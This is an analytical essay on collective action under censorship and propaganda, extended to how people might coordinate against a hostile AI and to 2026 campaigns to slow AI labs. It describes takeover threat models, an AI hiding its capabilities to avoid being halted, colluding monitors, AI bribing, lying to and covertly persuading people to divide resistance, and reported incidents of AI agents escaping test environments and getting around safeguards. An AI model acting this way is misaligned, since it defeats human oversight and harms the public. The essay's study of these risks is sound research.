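The messages a government suppresses are evidence of what it fears. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese social media sites in the first half of 2011. They did this before censors could remove the posts, then checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared. The posts covered 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game.

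King and colleagues traced 87 surges in posting to specific events, then compared the deletion rate during each surge with the rate on the same topic at other times. The rate during surges was on average 27 percentage points higher for events with "collective action potential", which included protests, news about people who had organised them, and nationalist issues that had drawn crowds before. For government policies and other news, it was slightly lower than usual.

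Whether a post criticised or supported the government made no measurable difference to whether censors deleted it. They deleted about 80% of both kinds of post about three collective-action events that the researchers examined closely, and about 10% of both kinds on three sensitive policy topics, including the one-child policy. They left up a post that called a city government "shameless with greed", but removed one that condemned a bomber and praised the government's compensation for demolished homes. They also removed a false rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation, which had sent crowds rushing to the shops.

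This method missed posts that automatic filters had stopped before publication. In *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) therefore had assistants write 1,200 posts and submitted them to 100 sites, randomly varying what each account posted. Filters held back 40% of the submissions, and 63% of those never appeared. Posts about four collective-action events were still about 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be censored than posts about other events, and criticism again made no consistent difference.

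*Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts this explanation with an argument by Tai (2014) that the Communist Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a riot over seized land may both attract imitators and make the government look bad. Censors deleted even posts that supported the government, which favours King and colleagues' explanation, but readers can learn of a riot from a post that defends the police. Neither fear of protest nor fear for the party's legitimacy obviously explains why censors also deleted pornography at a consistently high rate.

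If the government was trying to prevent protest, its censors acted as though news of collective action leads to more of it. A government that expected big protests to keep other people at home would have had less reason to hide them. But deleting a post also removes practical information, such as where to meet, that could help people protest whichever game they are in.

The tolerance of criticism is more surprising because, in Kuran's theory, hidden discontent helps a government survive, and these censors let people see how angry others were. King and colleagues suggest that criticism helps leaders identify and replace bad local officials. Leaders may also have thought that people who knew others were angry would still stay at home if they never saw anyone act on it. However, the data don't cover arrests or self-censorship, and a government can leave an angry post online and still arrest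 the person who wrote it.

### Propaganda that everyone expects

Rulers can also exaggerate their own strength. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2011) explains why this can work even when people know the ruler is exaggerating.

In his model, a regime's strength is the share of citizens who must revolt to bring it down, and each citizen gets slightly different news about that strength. Suppose people revolt if they think the revolt has at least a 25% chance of succeeding. Without propaganda, this is a standard global game, in which regimes fall if their strength is below 75%.

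Now suppose regimes can spend resources to make the news about their strength look better. The weakest don't, because they would fall anyway, and the strongest hardly need to. Regimes in between exaggerate by different amounts, and in the simplest version of the model they all end up looking equally strong. Citizens know that their regime is probably exaggerating but can't tell by how much.

If the news is precise, nearly all citizens see almost the same inflated strength, so a small exaggeration can deter nearly everyone. As the news becomes more precise, the strength a regime needs to survive falls from 75% towards zero. Even a regime that a tenth of the population could overthrow would then survive.

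In this model, propaganda succeeds because citizens have to guess how other citizens will interpret the news. It wouldn't work on a single opponent with the power of the whole crowd. With very precise news, that opponent could work out the regime's true strength and overthrow it whenever it was weak enough to fall.

A regime that can influence the news therefore benefits when there is more of it, but is hurt when it becomes more reliable. In the simplest version, a given percentage increase in reliability has twice the effect of the same increase in quantity. Propaganda can also backfire. If the news is very imprecise and exaggeration becomes steadily more expensive, a regime would be safer if it could convince people that it never exaggerates.

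Like other global games, Edmond's assumes that people are in an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, the regime would be wasting its money.

Edmond's main model has no opposition leader. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* adds one, who spends resources to make the regime look weaker, and assumes that citizens take what they hear at face value. Neither side spends anything when the regime is so strong or so weak that the outcome is certain. At the tipping point, where the regime is indifferent between fighting on and giving up, only the opposition spends on propaganda, because it still gains from winning. It spends more when citizens' information is precise and they give up little by joining.

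A regime that suddenly stops boasting might therefore be close to collapse. But silence isn't a dependable sign of weakness, because in Edmond's model a regime that is barely strong enough to survive exaggerates.

### Sending the wrong message

A ruler who misjudges the game may bring out people who would have stayed at home. In an assurance game, exaggerating the size of the crowd reassures people who were waiting for others to join, and each person who joins then reassures more. When choices are substitutes, meaning that people are less likely to join if they expect others to, playing down the crowd also brings people out, but the damage is limited because a growing crowd discourages others from joining.

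In the calculation based on the German climate march, the same 10-point push raised turnout by only 6 points when a growing crowd discouraged people from joining, but by 30 points when it encouraged them. A ruler who doesn't know which game opponents are playing should therefore usually make the opposition look small.

A heavy police presence may also embolden people who read it as a "signal of fear," Lukyanov (2025) warns in *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game*. This is plausible, but his formal result is narrower. In the equilibria he studies, nobody attacks a ruler who visibly raises the cost of attacking. When people expect tougher measures, weak rulers are worse off because those measures cost more, while some strong rulers benefit if citizens' private information is poor.

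Kishishita, Takagi and Tung (2019), in *Concessions and Information Cascades in Autocracies*, find a clearer way for deterrence to backfire. One citizen decides whether to revolt, then a second sees that choice and decides whether to follow. Suppose a bad government and a tolerable one are equally likely, and the first citizen would revolt 70% of the time under a bad one and 30% under a tolerable one. If the first citizen revolts, the second can infer a 70% chance that the government is bad. If harsher punishment cuts those rates to 30% and 5%, the first citizen revolts less often, but a revolt now implies an 86% chance that the government is bad.

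Concessions to the first citizen have the same effect, because someone who revolts despite better treatment must have strong reasons. The ruler faces fewer first revolts, but each is more likely to spread.

### Making support visible

Opponents in an assurance game need to show one another how many of them there are, preferably all at once. For example, they could agree to bang pots from their windows at nine o'clock. Everyone on the street would hear the noise and know that the others could hear it too, and the police would struggle to identify who was making it. Independent newspapers and private conversations also help, because they let people check what the ruler has told them.

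A public count can backfire if it reveals low support, as the Kyrgyz experiment suggests. Organisers could count supporters in secret and publish only a good result, but people who knew about the count would take silence as bad news. An assurance contract, a pledge to act that binds only if enough others make the same pledge, reduces this problem. If the organisers keep the names secret until 10,000 people have signed, early signers don't expose themselves for a movement too small to protect them. Everyone then learns of the support at the same time, when the list is published. But the organisers would have to keep the unfinished list from the police, and the pledge wouldn't give a determined free rider any reason to sign.

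If people are tempted to leave the work to others, publishing 10,000 names could encourage them to stay at home. The organisers might do better to tell people which jobs still need doing and ask groups of friends to do them together.

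## Which game would people be in if they had to resist a hostile AI?

Suppose AI systems are gaining power while pursuing goals their developers did not intend, and people, firms or states could still stop them by acting together. They might switch the systems off, refuse to sell them chips and electricity, or enforce laws against using them. If everyone else did this, would you rather join in or leave it to the others?

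Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can anticipate what others will do, and are roughly as powerful as humans. Much weaker systems would pose little risk, and much stronger ones would need strategy no more than a person stepping on an anthill does. Game theory is therefore useful mainly for systems between these extremes.

Christiano (2023) uses "takeover" in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* to mean the total disempowerment of humanity. In the future he thinks most likely to lead to takeover, AI systems already run factories, data centres and investment firms, write most code, and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. Few people understand what the systems are doing, so intervening is hard. Switching them off would also stop services that people depend on, so people would lose more by resisting.

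People may do nothing about a hostile AI because they don't know it is hostile, not because they are free riding or waiting for others to join them. Rebels usually know who the dictator is, but Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, shows that an AI may gain by hiding its abilities if people would halt it on discovering them. An AI that shared people's goals could have the same reason to hide, so catching one doing this wouldn't prove that it was hostile. The two games apply only once people believe the danger is real, and predictions about what they would do then rest mostly on assumed payoffs.

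### Users, developers and states

The case for a prisoner's dilemma is strongest for ordinary users. Safety from a hostile AI would benefit everyone, including people who kept using AI. Suppose a country has a million users, each of whom would lose $500 by giving up AI and would pay $10 million to avoid a takeover. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being pivotal, then by Tullock's calculation giving up AI is worth only $10 to a selfish user, who would therefore keep using it even with their own survival at stake. Concern for others would change this, as it does in an ordinary revolt. Someone who valued each fellow citizen's safety at 1% of their own would gain another $100,000 from the same chance.

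One developer can make far more difference than one user, but it has more to gain from carrying on. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two developers choose between safe and unsafe work in every round. Unsafe work yields 2.4 against a safe competitor and 2 against an unsafe one, while safe work yields only 1 and 0.6 respectively. But unsafe work builds up a risk of losing everything. Over a whole race, two developers who always work safely can expect 59 each, while two who always work unsafely can each expect 68 times their chance of avoiding disaster. Both would be better off working safely if the risk of disaster were above about 13%, even though unsafe work has the higher immediate payoff in every round.

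In that game, each developer risks only itself, but a hostile AI would endanger everyone. The type of game then depends on how much danger one project creates by itself. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) finds that the decision to let AI systems build better AI systems can be a prisoner's dilemma if the risks from different projects add up, and a stag hunt if they don't.

For example, suppose that building a dangerous system gains a developer 1, and that two such systems would do 1.5 of harm to each developer. Your payoffs depend on whether one system would do half of that harm or all of it:

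| | One system does half the harm | One system does all the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Neither of you builds | 0 | 0 |
| Only you build | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Only your competitor builds | −0.75 | −1.5 |
| You both build | −0.5 | −0.5 |

If one system does half the harm that two would, you do better by building one whether or not your competitor does. If one system does as much harm as two, you are in an assurance game, and you do better by holding back if you think your competitor's chance of holding back is above two thirds.

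*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes a similar argument about states racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It calls the race a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game, because the dangers are so extreme that each state should prefer that nobody builds it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

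These arguments depend on what governments believe. A government that felt sure it could control superintelligence might still want to build it alone, so two rival states could be playing different games. A state that wants a moratorium may then have to convince its rival both that the danger is real and that it will keep its own promise. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which applies the theory of social dilemmas to AI governance, cites a similar finding by the psychologist Robyn Dawes. He concluded from the experiments he reviewed that people cooperate more when they understand the dilemma and have reason to think that others won't defect.

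### When one holdout is enough

Whether resisting a hostile AI is an assurance game depends on whether one holdout could cause the disaster. It isn't enough that nobody would escape the disaster, because abstainers also suffer from a general failure in a prisoner's dilemma. They are still tempted to abstain because they expect the others to succeed without them.

Suppose ten firms each run a copy of a hostile AI system. A firm loses 10 in business if it switches its copy off, and every firm loses 100 if the AI takes over. Nine firms have already switched off. If eight shutdowns are enough to prevent a takeover, the tenth firm does better by leaving its copy running. But if a single running copy is enough for a takeover, it does better by switching off.

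When the firms are unsure of one another, each should switch off if its chance of being pivotal is above 10%:

| Chance that each other firm switches off | Chance of being pivotal if eight must switch off | Chance of being pivotal if all ten must |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 30% | 7.5% |
| 95% | 6% | 63% |

As a firm becomes more confident that the others will help, it stops helping if eight firms are enough but starts helping if all ten are needed. Shadmehr's easy and hard revolts follow the same pattern.

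Which case is more realistic depends on the AI. If it can copy itself to any data centre in the world, one careless country may be enough to keep it running. If it depends on chips from a few factories, the governments that control those factories could stop it without anyone else's help.

Suppliers face a stronger temptation than the ten firms do. If every other seller refuses to deal with a hostile AI, the last one can charge it a very high price. In Mohseni's model, several identical groups that could each supply what an AI needs will undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have got without a deal, however badly the AI needs the input. A coalition that controls the whole supply can avoid this undercutting, but then only the coalition has leverage, and everyone else depends on how it treats them.

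An AI that can anticipate all this will take it into account before it acts. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes an AI that needs zinc and can either buy it from people or steal it. If people can credibly threaten to punish theft, the AI does better by trading, even though it doesn't care about their welfare. People also lose something by punishing the AI, but in this model they act through a government, so they have already solved their collective-action problem. If each person left the punishing to others, the threat would not be credible and the AI would steal.

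### A movement that needs every member

*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models a related conflict, over AI that replaces human work. Park and Tegmark wanted to know why people losing their livelihoods to AI get so little help from those who may be next. Their example is digital artists. Many of them decided in 2022 that the threat was overblown, but AI-generated art improved enormously within a year.

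One side in the model wants to restrict AI to uses that assist workers instead of replacing them. The other side, which includes AI companies, wants to prevent such restrictions. The first side consists of m parts and the second of n, and they fight a series of battles, each between one part from each side. After each battle, the front line moves one part toward the loser, until one side has no parts left.

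Let s be the second side's total strength divided by the first side's. Splitting a side into more parts makes each part weaker, so the first side's chance of winning a battle is 1 / (1 + x), where x = sm/n. Its chance of winning the whole conflict, unless x is exactly 1, is

q = (1 − xᵐ) / (1 − xᵐ⁺ⁿ).

If the AI companies and their allies were four times as strong as the workers' movement but split into ten parts, a united movement would have a 60% chance of winning. Its chance would fall to 39% if it split into two parts, and to 0.1% if it split into five.

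When a movement is split in two, its members must decide whether to unite, for example by having actors and illustrators pay for each other's lawsuits. Uniting costs each member c at the start, and victory brings each of them b in every later year. If members discount the future at rate r, victory is worth b / (eʳ − 1) in total to each of them. A member gains from uniting if the increase in q, the probability of victory, multiplied by that total is greater than c.

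If victory would really be worth $1,000 a year to each member, the most that different members would pay to unite is:

| Member | Difference | Most they would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Patient and well informed | Discounts the future at 5% a year | $4,160 |
| Myopic | Discounts the future at 50% a year | $330 |
| Naive | Thinks victory is worth only $100 a year | $420 |
| Defeatist | Thinks the other side is 20 times as strong | $10 |
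| Complacent | Thinks the two sides are equally strong | Nothing |
| Collaborator | Expects to gain if the other side wins | Nothing |

The complacent member would refuse to unite even if it required no sacrifice. This member estimates that the movement has a 96% chance of winning if it stays split in two and a 90% chance if it unites. Uniting lowers the odds because, in this model, a united movement that loses its first battle loses the whole conflict.

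Park and Tegmark assume that a coalition needs every member's consent, and that nobody incurs c unless it forms. Members can't free ride, because a single refusal stops the coalition from forming. They also can't end up alone, because a member who agrees loses nothing if somebody else refuses. This is in effect an assurance contract that every member must sign. The model can explain why people who misjudge the stakes or the odds don't unite, but it leaves out free riding and the fear of acting alone. Real movements seldom give every member a veto, and one that did would be easy to divide, because its opponent would need to win over only one person.

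The evidence for the model is also thin. Park and Tegmark describe it as preliminary, and most of it is historical examples. In 1796–97, Napoleon divided a larger force of Piedmontese and Austrian troops and defeated them one after the other. In the United States, packaging companies set up the anti-littering group Keep America Beautiful, which shifted attention from their products to the people who dropped them. Examples that fit the model show that dividing opponents can work, but not how often it fails or how often a divided movement wins anyway.

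Park and Tegmark also collected statements by people in the AI industry that could make others defeatist or complacent. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, compared worrying about AI to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars". The speakers may believe what they say, and Park and Tegmark acknowledge that such remarks don't prove an intention to divide anyone.

### What happens if people wait

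Waiting is especially harmful if people are losing their power over AI. In Mohseni's model, people have leverage because the AI needs what they supply and because they can damage it if bargaining fails. An AI that doesn't care about people will leave them better off than they were before AI only if these two sources of leverage together exceed the share of resources that people need.

For example, if AI doubles what people can get from the same resources, they need half of all resources to live as well as before. Suppose the AI would lose 40% of its output without their help, and they could destroy another 20%. Their leverage is then 60%, which is more than the half they need. If the AI comes to need them for only 10% of its output, their leverage falls to 30%, and the AI would not accept any deal that leaves them as well off as before.

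Mohseni assumes that AI will come to need people less. If so, resisting it may require more people, which could change the game. At first, a few governments or chip makers might be able to stop a hostile AI, and everyone else would be tempted to leave it to them. Later, stopping it might take nearly everyone, and each person would need assurance that the others would act. Eventually, even all of humanity acting together might be too weak. People who put off acting because they expect another chance, as citizens do in Gieczewski and Kocak's model of protest, could find that resistance had become much harder or impossible.

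### When the divider is an AI

A human ruler can negotiate with only a limited number of people, but an AI could hold private conversations with millions at once. It could therefore make each person a different offer, which is usually a cheaper way to break up a revolt than offering everyone the same thing. But as with a human ruler's bribes, paying your neighbour would keep you at home too only if the AI told you about the payment and you believed it.

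A hostile AI might also lie to you that other people had accepted bribes. Lying would cost less than paying real bribes, and if the AI controlled your messages and news, you would find the claim hard to check. Talking to your neighbour in the street could expose the lie, so people who expected to need one another would be wise to keep ways of communicating that don't depend on AI.

An AI might also know more about individuals. Dictators struggle to find out how close people are to rebelling, because people hide it, but people may reveal more to an assistant they talk to every day. In Granovetter's square, 100 people have thresholds from 0 to 99. Suppose a divider can send one of them home. If it chooses at random, an average of about 50 people will still riot, because everyone with a lower threshold than the missing person goes ahead. If it knows the thresholds, it can send home the person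 with a threshold of 0, who would have started the riot, and nobody riots. Real crowds are probably less fragile, since somebody else may join before their threshold is reached and fill the gap.

A hostile AI would find bribery harder than a human ruler would in one respect, because money is no use to people who expect a takeover to kill them. The AI would also have to promise to treat them well afterwards. Goldstein argues that such bargains are hard to trust when one side's power is growing, because that side will be able to demand new terms later. Myerson's analysis of autocrats leads to the same conclusion, since a leader who expects no more challengers can't credibly promise anything.

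Mohseni suggests creating ways to hold AI to its promises while people can still halt its development, but these would still have to bind an AI that might later outwit whoever enforced them. Goldstein's proposals include limiting increases in AI capabilities and giving AI systems a role in democratic institutions.

The AI doesn't need to make such promises to people who think it is harmless, because they will keep working for it in return for ordinary wages or useful services. A hostile AI may therefore gain more from hiding its intentions than from bribing people who already understand them.

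Hostile AI systems could also have trouble acting together. Goldstein imagines them pooling money, penalising those that don't cooperate, and eventually forming a government. Until then, people might be able to offer one system a deal for exposing the others. Christiano's central question is whether all the AI systems, including those that monitor the others, could turn against people at once.

Mohseni gives a simple model of the monitoring problem. Suppose friendly AI systems leave 20% of their resources to people while hostile ones keep everything, and systems spread in proportion to what they keep. If all the monitors are friendly, they catch 80% of hostile systems and take half the resources of each one they catch. But if the monitors come from the same population, they catch fewer as hostile systems spread. With these numbers, hostile systems die out if they make up less than half of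 the population and take over if they make up more. Monitors from outside that population would prevent this decline in detection.

### What experiments on AI persuasion have measured

There is better evidence on how well AI systems change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in written conversations about British policy. The AI systems moved people's opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance.

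AI could also get people to act. People who talked with an AI gave Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who had chatted about something unrelated. Professional fundraisers increased donations by only 7 pence.

AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it gave. It wrote an average of 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters. When limited to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the effect had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9. But even a temporary effect could be enough to defeat a resistance movement if it kept people at home for one decisive week.

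Those participants had signed up for a study and discussed whatever topic they were given. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. The researchers gave 3,160 people a chatbot that could help with everyday tasks. With some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their views on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

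After eight weeks, this had moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point in a hypothetical vote. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Four in ten people in the covert group never came across the arguments, even though the researchers tried to create more openings. A hostile AI might be less restrained and might have training in persuasion that this chatbot lacked. But Velez and colleagues also note that tailoring political messages to individuals has had modest effects in other research, so knowing people's thresholds may be less useful in practice than in Granovetter's square.

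Neither experiment measured whether people expected others to resist. In an assurance game, a divider can change only what people expect of one another, which might be easier than changing their politics. In Hong Kong, a single survey figure changed students' forecasts of turnout. But people who suspected an AI of being hostile would have more reason to distrust its forecasts than those students had to distrust the researchers. And if people were in a game of Chicken, convincing them that few others would resist could prompt them to resist.

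Covert persuasion is also risky for whoever attempts it. People in the covert group were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased, and were less willing to keep using it. A company that tried this might lose customers, while a hostile AI might reveal its hostility. But someone who notices this alone doesn't know that others have noticed too. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could check chatbots for politically slanted answers. If the auditors published their findings, people would also learn that others had seen the warning.

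## What have campaigns to restrain AI shown so far?

Campaigns to restrain AI have so far tried to influence companies and governments, not to stop a hostile AI, so they are only indirect evidence about how people would resist one. Their supporters risked a job or a contract rather than their lives. But each campaign needed many people or firms to act together, and each implied a reason they hadn't already.

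### A march that needs 100,000 pledges

*March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asks people to pledge to join the "Don't Build It" march in Washington for an international treaty banning superintelligence. The organisers will schedule the march only if 100,000 people sign, because they think a large march can be powerful but a small one can send the wrong message.

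This is an assurance contract, a pledge that binds only if enough other people make it. Suppose the march succeeds if at least 100,000 people go, and everyone who pledges keeps their word. With the payoffs used earlier for a revolt that needs a minimum number of people, you would get:

| Pledges from other people | If you pledge | If you don't (assurance game) | If you don't (prisoner's dilemma) |
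|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 99,999 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exactly 99,999 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 100,000 or more | 3 | 2 | 4 |

If too few people sign, you stay at home and get 1, rather than the 0 for marching in a failed protest. In the assurance game, pledging is therefore never worse than not pledging, so you don't have to guess what other people will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, the contract also removes the fear of marching alone, but you still do better by letting others sign unless yours is the deciding pledge.

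A slow count can still discourage people from signing in an assurance game, because signers must be ready to travel to Washington, usually with about a month's notice. If avoiding that commitment is worth 0.05 to you, and your own pledge won't decide the matter, signing is worthwhile only if you think the chance of reaching the target is above 5%. The contract can then move the assurance problem from the march to the pledge, because people who see a very low count may put the chance below 5% and not sign, which keeps the count low.

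The page's designer, who writes as Raemon, was aware of this. In *Conditional Kickstarter for the "Don't Build It" March*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Raemon reported 711 pledges and hoped to pass 1,000, the smallest number at which people might think the march could really happen. By the end of May 2026 the page showed 1,056 pledges, about 1% of the target, and another 1,896 people had asked only for updates. Passing 1,000 had not led to anything like the growth the march would need.

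The pledge is a poor measure of how many people want to march. Raemon described it as a low-effort experiment that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation behind it, might promote harder later. Some readers agreed with the demand but not with the page's near-certainty that superintelligence would kill everyone. Another reader said that even with 30 days' notice, fewer than half of all possible dates would suit them.

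Readers also disagreed about how many marchers to aim for. One proposed starting with 10,000 people in San Francisco, since a successful small march can attract people to a larger one. Moscow's protests against electoral fraud in 2011 grew after the first big rally showed that it was safe to attend. Raemon replied that organising 10,000 people might take nearly as much work as organising 100,000, and that supporters would be more willing to make one big effort than several. Another reader said they would fly to Washington to join 100,000 people but not 10,000, so a lower target, though easier to reach, would give people like them less reason to come.

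MIRI cannot make people keep their pledge to march. In an assurance game, it may not need to, because people who expect 100,000 others to march will want to go. But people who would rather free-ride could sign and then stay home.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a similar contract for people who build AI. Researchers would promise to stop work on making models more capable for some number of months if enough colleagues at every leading lab promised the same. A website would show how many people had signed at each lab, without naming the lab, and would keep signers' names secret until the condition was met. Researchers who walked out could lose their jobs, and those on some US visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. The organisers would also have to verify where each signer worked without alerting the employer, a problem the proposal does not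 fully solve.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to let the US military use their systems for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Employees of its rivals Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, and that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand." According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed by Thursday evening, some of them anonymously.

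Then Anthropic's negotiations collapsed. The government cancelled the company's contracts and labelled it a supply-chain risk, a label previously used only for foreign companies. Within hours OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, "seemingly agreeing to terms Anthropic had rejected" (Nolan 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). Nearly 900 people eventually signed the letter. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in March, and OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics resigned over the deal.

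The letter was based on the theory that the companies were in an assurance game, in which each would refuse as long as the others did. If so, they only needed to find out whether the others would refuse. The signers wanted the letter to "create shared understanding and solidarity", a phrase quoted by the blogger Manton Reece. Shared understanding is close to the idea of common knowledge.

OpenAI's deal counts against that theory, because OpenAI signed it knowing that Anthropic had refused. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would do this, since a rival's refusal leaves a contract for the company to win.

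But a company in an assurance game might have done the same. OpenAI's leaders may not have known what Google would do, and they couldn't learn it from the letter, since its signers didn't run Google. The government had also just punished a company for refusing alone, and in an assurance game that makes other companies need more confidence that they won't be alone before they join. And if OpenAI's leaders thought their deal protected what they cared about, they wouldn't have regarded it as giving in. The test would have been better if all three companies had known one another's intentions before any of them answered the Pentagon.

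An earlier case shows the limits of persuading one company at a time. In 2018, Google employees objected to Project Maven, which used AI to analyse aerial surveillance images for the US military. Their objections contributed to Google's decision not to renew its contract, but Amazon and Microsoft then took over the work.

### A promise to pause if everyone else does

The campaign Stop The AI Race (2026) tried to remove the risk of acting first. It asked the head of every major AI lab to publicly promise to stop developing the most advanced models if every other lab in the world credibly did the same. Independent auditors would check that they had all stopped. A lab that made this promise would lose nothing as long as any other lab refused.

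The campaign reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in early 2026 that he would be open to this, but that international coordination was a major obstacle. It also reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said at Davos that if coordination were possible, he would meet Hassabis "right now" and agree to pause. Amodei also argued that he couldn't slow down while geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology.

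On 21 March the campaign marched to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI to ask Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman to promise to stop development if everyone else does. Campbell (2026) reports in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* that dozens of people came. In September, Altman and Musk both endorsed Amodei's call for slower development, but endorsing a slowdown is not the same as making that promise.

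A head's willingness to make the promise wouldn't show which game the labs are in. The promise binds nobody until everyone makes it, so any lab can prevent a pause by refusing. If the others have all signed, signing brings a joint pause, worth 3 in the two-neighbour games, while refusing leaves everyone racing, worth 1. Labs should therefore sign in both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game, provided they expect everyone to keep the agreement. Once the pause began, a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would want to resume work in secret, while a lab in an assurance game would not.

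Requiring unanimity also makes the contract fragile, as it does the coalitions in Park and Tegmark's model. If each of seven labs had an independent 90% chance of agreeing, there would be only a 48% chance that all seven would agree. Each lab could also demand something in return for signing.

Hassabis did not sign a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month moratorium, because only the signers would have stopped. The conditional promise addresses that objection. But he also argued that a long pause could make things worse, because computer chips would keep improving and small developers could do far more with them when the pause ended. Someone who believes this might not want a long pause even if everyone else agreed to it, in which case the obstacle is neither free riding nor a lack of assurance.

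### The loss from slowing alone

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition to the US government. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow the whole field down. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for the option to slow down, not for a slowdown now.

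The petition had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison reports 1,324 in early August. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz quotes figures showing that, soon after publication, about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition, and OpenAI helped shape its wording, so this wasn't simply a staff revolt against employers.

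The signers wrote that each company and country faced intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls this "the classic prisoner's dilemma", because everyone might be safer if all slowed down, but any lab that slowed alone would risk defeat.

That reason fits an assurance game as well as a prisoner's dilemma, because nobody wants to act alone in either. The games differ in whether a lab would rather slow down too if its rivals all slowed down, or race ahead to take their customers. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in his comment on the petition that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", which could also be true in both games.

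Other signers seem to have had an assurance problem in mind. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because the petition helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination. He also wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Such common knowledge could change what labs do in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma they would also need something to stop them from cheating.

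David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, showed the same confusion. When the heads of the labs called for slower development in September, he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that refusing would show their call was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors. But a lab that sincerely preferred a joint slowdown would refuse to slow down alone in either game. Anthropic had argued that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without achieving much else (quoted in Downes 2026, a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

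Governments reason in the same way. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He was talking about what China will do, and did not say whether the United States would pause if China did. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead, which describes the loss from slowing alone.

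### From statements to delays

On September 12, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that labs must improve AI more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Musk endorsed it about an hour later. Altman followed at 12:30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m., nine hours after the essay appeared, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

As in Granovetter's crowds, each endorsement seems to have made the next one safer, but all four had other reasons to speak. OpenAI had revealed in July that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies, and Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown. On 3 September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) had called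 on the labs to negotiate a joint plan for pacing development. The labs were also privately discussing a new safety body, according to *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (International Business Times, 2026).

Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, with offices, badges and company laptops. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. This is a small sign that labs' choices can be strategic complements, but a lab gives up much less by admitting evaluators than by pausing.

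On 29 September the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House, agreeing to police themselves. The two leading companies have also independently delayed work. In September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet. Anthropic has postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, for its next model until at least January 2027. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called this delay a precaution rather than a response to an incident.

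### What would a lab do if all the others paused?

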